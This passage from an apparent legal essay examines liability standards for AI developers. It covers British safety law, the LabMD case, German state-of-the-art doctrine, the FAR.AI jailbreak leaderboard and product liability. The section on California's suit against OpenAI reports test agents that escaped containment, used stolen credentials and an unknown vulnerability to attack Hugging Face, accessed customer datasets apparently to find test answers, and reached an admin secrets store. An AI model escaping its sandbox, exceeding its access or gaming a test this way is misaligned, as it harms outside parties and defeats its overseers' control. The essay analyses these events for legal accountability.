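British safety law starts from the same balance but favours taking the precaution. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must ensure the safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and owes a similar duty to members of the public whom its business may affect. The phrase was already in use in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. The Court of Appeal replied that some roadways are more dangerous than others, and that the Board had not shown the cost was too high for this one.

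Lord Justice Asquith said that a court must weigh the risk against the sacrifice (money, time or trouble) needed to avert it. The defendant escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In Hand's notation, an employer must take the precaution unless B is greater than k × P × L, where k is a number well above 1. No statute fixes k. Safety regulators told the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s that they would use about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. In the earlier example, the second monitoring system cost twice what it saved. An American court would excuse the developer for leaving it out, but a British court might well not.

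The 1974 Act also reverses the burden of proof. Under section 40, once prosecutors have shown that an employer failed to ensure safety, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Prosecutors do not have to wait for an injury either. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing passers-by to a risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling towers, although nobody had proved that any of them had inhaled the bacteria.

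This standard combines the two kinds of duty. The word "ensure" sounds like a duty of result, but the qualification makes it a duty of conduct that the defendant has to prove it met.

The European Commission argued that even this British qualification was too lenient to comply with EU law. A 1989 EU directive says that employers must ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to work, and lets member states excuse them only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission read this as making employers responsible for every other accident. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05, 2007), the Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of what the directive did require. An AI law that says "ensure" without a qualification could lead to the same argument.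 A drafter can avoid it by adding the qualification or by stating that there is none.

### An order to be reasonable

A general duty of care becomes harder to use when a regulator turns it into an order. A billing manager at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, decided that LabMD's weak data security was an unfair practice. It ordered the company, which had stopped operating by then, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

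In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order because it did not tell LabMD to do, or stop doing, anything in particular. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that careless data security can be an unfair practice. They then imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had left out some measure. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme did not need the measure, the FTC's expert would say it did, and the order would give the judge no way to decide between them. The judge could not fairly punish LabMD for guessing wrong, and a judge who added the measure to the order would soon be managing the company's computer security.

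The decision limits what an agency can put into an order that carries penalties. A legislature can still enact a duty of reasonable care, and another court of appeals could disagree with the decision. But an order to maintain "reasonable safeguards against jailbreaks" would have the same defect, probably to a greater degree, because experts agree even less about jailbreaks than about data security.

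The judges noted that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. In response, the agency began in 2019 to require specific measures in its data security orders, such as staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing software updates, along with stricter outside assessments.

An AI regulator would similarly have to name the models and activities the order covers, the act it requires, the deadline, and the records that will prove compliance. For example, it could order a developer to screen all biology requests to a named model with a classifier, test that classifier every month against known jailbreaks, and fix or switch off the affected capability within 72 hours of confirming a universal jailbreak. A judge could check whether the developer took each of these steps without expert testimony on what is reasonable.

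Such detail goes out of date quickly. An order written in January might require a monthly test against attacks that are no longer used by June. The regulator can reduce the problem by setting a date to revise the list, or by requiring the developer to follow a written plan that the developer must update and the regulator must approve. Either way, the developer knows what it has to do before anyone can fine it for failing to.

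### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's own AI agents. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to complete tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack when, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently in search of answers to the test.

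No court has ruled on the state's allegations about OpenAI's conduct. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not negligence. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

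Choi explains that a negligence claim requires an actual injury, not just risky conduct, and that courts often reject claims for purely financial loss, although they have made exceptions for data breaches. The known damage at Hugging Face was fairly small. By suing over a nuisance and a business practice instead, the state can focus on the danger to everyone else.

The safeguards that the state says were missing mostly concern containment and supervision. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the protections of its public models during experiments. This is reasonable because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But it leaves the test environment as the only protection for outsiders, and the state alleges that this environment was flawed and that nobody was watching it properly. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later,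 from Hugging Face. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for by its own Preparedness Framework (the company's published safety policy).

The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, and had itself warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI could answer that nobody foresaw this particular route, in which the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That answer would probably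 fail in negligence law, because only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues had described that kind of harm two years earlier, in a hypothetical case where a computer worm written by a model escapes a developer's test environment and spreads to millions of machines.

In its complaint, the state also points to a pattern of earlier incidents, including ones at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Agents also allegedly gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, the probability in Hand's formula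 was high, and OpenAI was in a position to know it.

OpenAI has responded so far through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes an August statement in which OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning.

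The complaint about being singled out may have some force as a matter of fairness, but it is weaker as a defence because it resembles the tug owner's argument about radios. The industry does appear to share the practice. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the testing nonprofit METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. After *The T.J. Hooper*, that evidence could count against the other companies as easily as it excuses OpenAI. Four nonprofits had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together with OpenAI under the same state law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

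If OpenAI could better isolate its test environments in August, within weeks of the attack, doing so in June would presumably not have been too great a burden. But California's rules of evidence bar claimants from using later repairs to prove earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. The state would have to use other evidence, such as engineers' testimony or internal documents, to show that the precautions were available and affordable before July.

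California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any resulting profits. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a trivial amount for a company of this size. They could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

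The court orders therefore matter more, and they raise the same problem as *LabMD*. That decision does not bind a California judge, but an order to test models "safely" would be just as hard to enforce. It would be much easier to enforce an order that bars test agents from reaching the internet except through listed addresses and requires a person to review each alarm within an hour.

### Can a developer always document some care?

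Choi wants negligence law to focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Most AI regulation focuses on the technology, such as how much computing power went into a model, and he argues that this lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. In a negligence case, a court compares what they did with what a prudent colleague would have done. Courts can do this without new legislation. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, would have written a duty of reasonable care into statute, but the governor vetoed it days after Choi's essay appeared.

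Choi also considers two excuses that developers are likely to offer. One is that a malicious user hijacked the model, but courts have sometimes held that hijackers are a foreseeable danger. The other is that the model acted unpredictably. Choi finds this much less persuasive, because a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls is responsible for doing so. This reasoning closely fits the Hugging Face attack, which involved no hostile user.

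Van der Merwe and colleagues support negligence claims too, but as a supplement to regulation, which they look to instead for harms too large for any company to pay for. Lawsuits can take years, most settle before a court rules, and a victim may never learn that an AI system played a part in the injury.

A more basic objection is that a large developer can nearly always document some care. It will have test reports, a safety policy, risk committee minutes and a contract with outside testers. A jury that cannot judge the engineering may be impressed by the amount of paperwork. Kierans and colleagues recommend thorough documentation partly because it lowers a responsible company's exposure to liability, and they cite research among judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry that supports this. But they also describe how Japan's nuclear industry followed formally correct procedures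 while overlooking uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

The objection is weaker against Hand's test than it first appears. The claimant names a precaution that the defendant left out, and the court decides whether it was worth taking. Even with excellent maintenance records, the owner of the Anna C would still have had to explain why nobody was aboard. Paperwork can also help the claimant, as when the state uses OpenAI's own framework to show which monitoring the company thought necessary. This gives companies a reason to promise less in public, so a law that relies on their published policies should also set minimum requirements for what those policies contain.

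The claimant still has to know which precaution was missing, and the company usually holds that information. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Under the American rule, gaps in the evidence tend to favour the developer, because the claimant has to prove the case. Under section 40 of the British Act, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and it would have no evidence of this if it withheld its records.

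## What does a duty to match the state of the art require?

Courts that apply a reasonable-care standard have to weigh the cost of a precaution against a risk that nobody can measure well. Under a state-of-the-art duty, they can compare safeguards instead. This is easier when someone has tested rival products in the same way, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI did for four leading AI models in July 2026. Legislators still have to decide which techniques count as established, a question German lawyers have argued about since at least the 1970s.

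### Three levels of technology

The German federal justice ministry's manual for drafting laws, the *Handbuch der Rechtsförmlichkeit* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024), distinguishes three levels of technical protection that a statute can require.

The lowest level is the "generally accepted rules of technology". According to Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, a technique reaches this level when most experts accept it and it has proved itself in practice, even if it is not the best available. The phrase comes from building law. If a builder follows published norms, such as those of the German standards body DIN, courts presume that the work complies, and the customer has to prove otherwise. But norms can fall behind, and *Stand der Technik* warns contractors that they must also master newer techniques that have become generally established.

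The middle level is the "state of the art". It covers advanced methods that leading experts expect to achieve the statute's goal, and that have worked in practice or at least, where possible, in a trial. *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office (BAFU), adds that a business must be able to use the method at a reasonable cost. The method does not have to be generally accepted, so a judge cannot rely only on what most practitioners do and may have to settle a dispute between experts. Who has to prove compliance depends on the statute. Under some statutes, a company that follows named rules is presumed to comply, while a company that does something else must prove that its method is also state of the art.

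For very dangerous activities, a statute can require the "state of science and technology". The operator must then take the precautions that the latest research shows to be necessary. Janal notes in *Produktsicherheitsrecht* that this applies even if engineers cannot build them yet. If they can't, the operator cannot get a licence. Any serious doubt also counts against the operator, who needs the licence before starting.

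AI safeguards can move between these levels quickly. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers as research in February 2025 and used them in a commercial model that May. A German lawyer would probably say they went from the state of science to the state of the art in three months.

### A farmer and a nuclear reactor

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained the three levels in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and a man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for something as dangerous as plutonium, and referred the question to the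 Constitutional Court.

The judges upheld the Act. They ruled that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, and it had done so. But it did not have to write the safety requirements into the statute. Fixed requirements, even if anyone could draw them up, would hold back technical progress and safety. When a statute refers to current knowledge instead, an agency can demand more as scientists learn more, without waiting for parliament to amend the law. The Court called this a dynamic protection of fundamental rights, and accepted some legal uncertainty in return.

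The judges also held that the farmer must accept some risk. They read the Act as permitting a licence even if future damage could not be ruled out with absolute certainty, provided its probability was as low as possible. The graver the possible harm, the lower the probability had to be. Once an accident was ruled out as a matter of practical reason, they held, the remaining uncertainty came from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens had to bear it. A demand for absolute certainty would rule out most uses of technology.

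This passage does not fit jailbreaks very well, though AI developers might want to cite it. The judges were describing accidents that experts, using everything they knew, did not expect, whereas experts do expect jailbreaks and testers keep finding them. To rely on the passage, a developer would have to show that a catastrophe was practically excluded even after a successful jailbreak, for instance because the model knew too little to help or because account monitoring would catch the user in time.

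The Court also left the final responsibility with parliament, which must reconsider its decision if new dangers appear. Late in 2010 the German government announced a delay to the country's exit from nuclear power, but it resumed the exit after the Fukushima disaster a few months later (Kersten 2012). The Kalkar reactor never went into operation.

### A data breach in Bulgaria

Many more companies encounter the phrase in data protection law. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk. When choosing measures, they must take into account the state of the art, the cost, the kind of data processing involved, and the likelihood and severity of any harm to people.

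The state of the art is one factor among several. Schmitz argues that it is also objective, depending on what is available on the market rather than on what a particular organisation can afford. A small clinic's lack of money does not make its outdated software state of the art, but the clinic can argue that the best system would cost too much relative to the risk.

In July 2019 Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers and published personal data. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

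In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice instead required the organisation that suffered the breach to prove that its security measures were appropriate. A breach does not by itself show that they were inadequate, because the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and does not claim to eliminate it. The judges reasoned that people could rarely win compensation if they had to prove the measures inadequate, and that the burden gives organisations a reason to do everything in their power to prevent breaches.

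They also told national courts to identify the risks first and then examine the measures themselves, including how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice. An expert's report is not always necessary, since a recent review by an independent authority may be enough, and the court must not automatically accept an expert's conclusions. To escape liability, the organisation has to show that no failure of its own led to the damage, even if the attackers were outsiders.

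An AI law could adopt most of this. A successful jailbreak would not prove that the developer had broken the law, but the developer would have to show the court its test results and monitoring records. That would partly answer the worry that a large company can always document some care, because the court would consider whether the safeguards worked, not only how many policies the company had written.

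### Testing four models the same way

A judge still needs something to compare the safeguards with. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to assess whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. FAR.AI's leaderboard is an early attempt to provide one.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. The team then tried these combinations on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives,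 and cyberattacks. After two rounds of screening, they tested the most successful combinations on all 72 requests in a field. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least 75% of those requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
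| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one field. For cyberattacks alone, the estimated cost for that model fell to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking the models than as actual prices. The jailbreak counts are probably too low, because when people checked a sample of 600 answers, the automated scoring had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate enough to help an attacker.

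The zeros don't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are safe. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the success rate across the whole pool could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300,000 jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. It found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had found one in April. The security company F5 gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65.35 in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), which put it well down the ranking. A developer could lead one test and do badly in another, so a statute that relied on tests would have to specify which one counts.

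The leaderboard also measures only missed harm. A model that refused every request would rank first, and Fable 5's wide safety margin in biology may have helped its score. A court that compared models on this measure alone would reward overblocking.

FAR.AI ran these tests in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, and has promised to add new models as companies release them.

### A minimum built from competitors' defences

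FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, together with the results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds can reliably get practical help with the five kinds of harm. The threshold for "reliably" is lenient, since a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests about explosives would not count as universal on the leaderboard.

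FAR.AI considers this a fair minimum because several leading developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. These defences include filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check the model's written reasoning or internal signals. In German legal terms, they are probably state of the art, since they have worked in commercial products but not every leading company has fully adopted them.

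The standard would be most useful against a developer that fails it, because that developer could hardly argue that nothing better was available when two competitors had resisted the same attacks. But passing does not show that a developer's safeguards match the best, and FAR.AI warns that it does not certify a model as secure. If a legislature treated a pass as full compliance, the duty would require nothing beyond this minimum.

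### Secret defences and self-interested experts

Developers have good reasons to keep some defences secret, since a full description would help attackers and competitors. FAR.AI likewise shares details of successful jailbreaks only with governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established researchers. Outside testers who find a jailbreak often have to sign confidentiality agreements, and then depend on a company with an incentive to play down their findings (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he has an interest in more openness, but he also has direct experience of the problem. A judge trying to establish the state of the art might find that most of the people who know it work for the defendant or a competitor, or are bound by confidentiality agreements.

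It is also unclear whether a secret defence counts as part of the state of the art. Schmitz suggests that a tool may not be truly available if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. The same reasoning would exclude a method that nobody outside one company knows. A leading developer could then keep the legal standard low for the whole industry by not publishing its defences. Tests like FAR.AI's reduce this problem because the testers, with only ordinary access to the models, could show that a defence held without learning how it worked.

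Leading companies might also push for a high standard. A developer that already runs expensive classifiers loses little if the law requires them, while a new competitor has to build them before it can sell anything. Some leading companies are already drafting shared rules, such as the planned scale for jailbreak severity. But an industry may equally ask a regulator to approve its members' current practices, and Schmitz points out that what an industry considers best practice can fall short of the state of the art.

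The German justice ministry's manual warns that a private body gains considerable power if a statute presumes that anyone who follows its rules has complied. The ministry recommends such a clause only when the body follows a public procedure and a contract secures the state's influence. Under the alternative used for workplace safety, a committee identifies rules that match the state of the art, and the presumption arises only after the labour ministry publishes them. An employer may still protect its workers in another way.

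An AI regulator could similarly ask a committee that included independent testers to propose a set of attacks that safeguards must resist. The regulator would publish at least the general categories of attack, and developers would still choose their own defences. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, already does something comparable for ordinary computer security in *State of the art*, where it assesses individual measures by a published method and invites public comment.

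### Small developers and open weights

If the state of the art is objective, a startup with ten employees has to meet the same standard as Google. Under the GDPR, the startup can at least rely on cost and risk, which are separate factors. In the Bulgarian case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, also wanted courts to consider the organisation's technological capacity (SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*). That is reasonable for a company that holds a customer list, but harder to defend for one whose model could help with a biological weapon, because the danger to the public does not depend on the company's size. A small company that cannot afford adequate safeguards could still build on a larger developer's model or leave out the dangerous capability.

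Developers that publish their models' weights have a more basic problem, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and change how it generates answers. FAR.AI tested only models that run on their developers' servers, where the company can place filters around the model and monitor accounts. To write many of its harmful requests and sample answers, FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights.

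A court would have to decide which other models to compare a model's safeguards with. If it chose hosted models, almost every powerful open-weight model would fail, and the duty would amount to a ban on publishing weights above a certain level of capability. The court could instead compare open-weight models only with each other, but then a developer could comply with safeguards that a skilled user can remove in an afternoon. A legislature that uses the phrase "state of the art" without naming the comparison leaves this choice to the first court that hears a case.

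### Keeping up after release

A law that refers to changing technology also has to specify when the developer must meet the standard. Article 25 of the GDPR, which covers privacy in the design of data processing, requires organisations to consider the state of the art both when they plan the processing and while they carry it out. Schmitz concludes that they have to follow technical progress constantly. EU product liability law, by contrast, has traditionally given producers a defence if no one could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

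For hosted AI models, a continuing duty makes more sense. The developer can replace a classifier without releasing a new model, and attackers may find new methods within weeks. But an update can weaken protection in some fields even as it improves it in another. FAR.AI's expert combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four fields. A developer would therefore have to repeat its tests in every field after a major change.

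The duty should also give companies time to catch up, so that they are not in breach the day after a competitor introduces a better defence. A regulator could set a deadline that runs from the day it recognises the new defence, perhaps 90 days for a general improvement and a few days for a defence against a jailbreak already in use. For a model with published weights, a continuing duty could cover only new versions and the services the developer still runs.

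### When the best safeguard is not good enough

A comparison with competitors also fails when all of them have poor safeguards. A developer that only had to match the best of the four platforms in the GAO's covert tests could comply and still help someone plan an attack. The leading company would also have no legal reason to improve.

Under the German definition, a technique counts as state of the art only if leading experts think it makes achieving the law's goal appear assured, so what the duty requires depends on that goal. If the goal is that a model never assists with a biological weapon, perhaps no current safeguard qualifies, and a standard meant to be moderate becomes absolute. The best current safeguards might qualify if the goal is instead to make such assistance rare and difficult. The legislature has to choose the goal, because a general phrase about safety would leave courts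 to guess which one it meant.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited its own *Kalkar* reasoning in a 2021 ruling on climate law. It held that dynamic protection is no argument against legislation when the law's task is to make new developments possible rather than just keep pace with them. For AI, this suggests that a duty to match the state of the art works reasonably well against developers who lag behind their competitors, but that lawmakers would have to set a target themselves where no developer has an adequate safeguard.

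For the gravest harms, they could go further and adopt the rule that German law applied to the reactor. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to show a regulator that its precautions were sufficient according to the latest research. If researchers had not yet found sufficient precautions, the developer could not release the model, even if it compared well with other models.

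## What does strict liability do when a defect cannot be removed?

Strict product liability can compensate victims who would get nothing under a duty of conduct, but only if the product was defective. Courts have disagreed for decades about whether a danger that nobody can remove counts as a defect. Many of the most useful cases concern hepatitis in donated blood. The question is now pressing for AI developers in the European Union, where new product liability rules that cover software apply from December 9, 2026.

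### Three kinds of defect

American courts distinguish three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million, and the maker is liable for it even if it took all possible care. A design defect affects every unit because the design itself is unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger or how to avoid it.

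A weakness that allows a jailbreak looks like a design defect, since everyone who uses a hosted model gets the same weights and filters. A claimant might prefer to call one harmful answer a manufacturing defect, meaning a flaw in a single unit, because the developer's care would then be irrelevant. But that would treat each answer as a separate product, and courts have generally refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia.

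Courts use two main tests for design defects. The consumer expectations test comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under this test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a chair that collapses, but less well for a product that few people understand. Ordinary users probably expect that a chatbot will not encourage suicide, but it is much less clear what they expect when an expert spends a week trying to jailbreak it.

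Under the Institute's Restatement (Third) (1998), the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The court weighs the alternative's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness against the harm it would have prevented, a test close to Hand's formula for negligence. Although the court in theory judges the product, in practice it decides whether the engineers should have designed it differently. If no available design would have prevented the injury, the claim usually fails, as a negligence claim would.

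In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court refused to make claimants prove an alternative design, partly because that requirement would bring negligence back into strict liability. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), claimants can either rely on consumer expectations or show that the design caused the injury. If they choose the second option and show causation, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

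The alternative design test gives little protection to a developer whose safeguards are worse than its competitors'. A plaintiff injured by someone who used Grok 4.5 could cite, as safer alternatives, the two rival models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in July. If that person had used one of those rivals instead, the plaintiff might have to propose a model without the dangerous capability, and courts often reject such a proposal as a different product rather than a safer version of the same one.

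### Useful products that nobody can make safe

Comment k to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement covers valuable products that nobody knows how to make safe. Its example is the rabies vaccine, which often caused serious injury at the time but was worth taking because the disease is almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. Courts have applied the rule mainly to prescription drugs and medical devices.

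An AI developer could similarly argue that its model is useful, that nobody can make it immune to jailbreaks, and that the company has warned everyone about this. But the patient who bears a vaccine's risk also gets its benefit and can weigh the two. The victim of a jailbreak may be a stranger who has never used the model or seen a warning. The rabies patient also had no safer choice, whereas a developer can often remove a dangerous capability or restrict it to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

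### Infected blood in Illinois

Blood seemed an obvious candidate for comment k because hospitals needed it and, in the 1960s, had no reliable way to detect hepatitis in it. *Liability for Serum Hepatitis in Blood Transfusions* notes that American courts had uniformly rejected claims from patients who caught hepatitis from transfusions, until the supreme courts of Illinois and Pennsylvania broke with that trend.

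In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois court treated blood as a product and the hospital as its seller. The court read comment k as covering only products that are dangerous even when pure, and refused to apply it because a virus had made this blood impure. The hospital argued that nobody could have found the virus, but the court replied that accepting this defence would in effect bring back negligence.

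The Illinois legislature changed the law within a year. It classified the supply of blood as a service and replaced strict liability with a duty to take due care and follow professional standards, judged by the current state of medicine. Nearly every other state passed a similar law, known as a blood-shield statute. Illinois legislators explained that liability without fault would make treatment with blood harder to get. Because the statute named the product and defined the duty, it gave suppliers much more certainty about what they had to do than a court gives by applying comment k to one product at a time.

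### Infected blood in England

An English judge reached a result like the Illinois court's, and Parliament did not overturn it. *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001) concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood since March 1988. Specialists had known since the 1970s that some blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis, and they thought it affected 1% to 3% of British blood. Scientists identified the virus only in the spring of 1988. A test followed in 1989, but specialists worried that it would miss infected blood and reject clean blood, the same two errors that an AI classifier makes. Routine screening began in September 1991.

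The claimants relied on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented a 1985 European directive, and did not allege negligence. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking all circumstances into account. The blood authorities argued that one of these circumstances was that nobody could have avoided the infections, so the public could expect reasonable precautions but not perfectly clean blood. They also said they had to supply hospitals.

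Mr Justice Burton rejected these arguments. European legislators had wanted to spare claimants an inquiry into what the producer could have done, yet he had just spent about 20 days hearing evidence on that question. He remarked that an argument that looked like fault was an argument about fault. The public had never accepted the risk, because doctors knew about it but rarely told their patients. UK Parliament's *HL Deb 29 March 2001 vol 624 cc409-12* (2001) records that the minister Lord Hunt told the House of Lords three days after the judgment that the public could now expect blood to be "100 per cent safe".

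Burton distinguished standard products, which perform as the producer intended, from non-standard ones, which are worse than others in the same series. An infected bag of blood was non-standard because 99 bags out of 100 would do no harm. A model that people can jailbreak is more like a standard product, since every copy has the same weakness. Burton thought that even for standard products, it didn't matter whether the producer could have avoided the defect, but he would have let a court consider comparable products, the warnings, and whether society accepts the risk. AI developers would have a somewhat better argument than the blood authorities that society accepts the risk, because several have publicly admitted that their safeguards can fail. But Burton doubted that even an express warning would always be enough.

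His ruling is an imperfect precedent for a defect that nobody can prevent, because he also found that the authorities could have taken precautions that would have materially reduced the number of infections. He made this finding in case a higher court disagreed with him about avoidability.

### Two cases about artificial hips

Later English judges were more sympathetic to producers. In *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), a steel part of a patient's artificial hip had broken about three years after surgery, but Mr Justice Hickinbottom decided that the hip was not defective. vLex's *A v National Blood Authority and Another (No. 1)* (2001) quotes him calling Burton's judgment "monumental", but he disagreed with much of it. He reasoned that no medical product is completely safe, so a court may have to consider its benefits, whether a regulator approved it, and how easily the producer could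 have reduced the risk. He also found the distinction between standard and non-standard products unhelpful.

*Gee v DePuy International* (2018) involved more than 300 patients whose metal hips had shed debris into the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews agreed that avoidability could be relevant. Every artificial hip can fail, so she did not treat the possibility of failure as a defect in itself. The patients had to show that this hip was less safe than the public could expect when it went on sale, and a comparison with other hips did not show that.

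A developer would much prefer the reasoning in *Gee*. Since people can jailbreak every leading model, a claimant would have to prove that the model in question was worse than it should have been, probably by comparing it with competitors. All three rulings came from High Court judges, who do not have to follow one another. The comparison with hip replacements is also imperfect, because a surgeon can discuss the risk of failure with the patient before the operation, but an AI developer cannot discuss it with everyone who might be attacked with a jailbroken model's help.

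### The new European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, although a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules. Software now counts as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, this includes AI systems that people use over the internet.

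Information is still not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. A developer will argue that its model's answers are information too, like the contents of a book, and the claimant will reply that the defect is in the system that produced them. The recitals do not settle which argument is right, and many jailbreak cases could depend on it.

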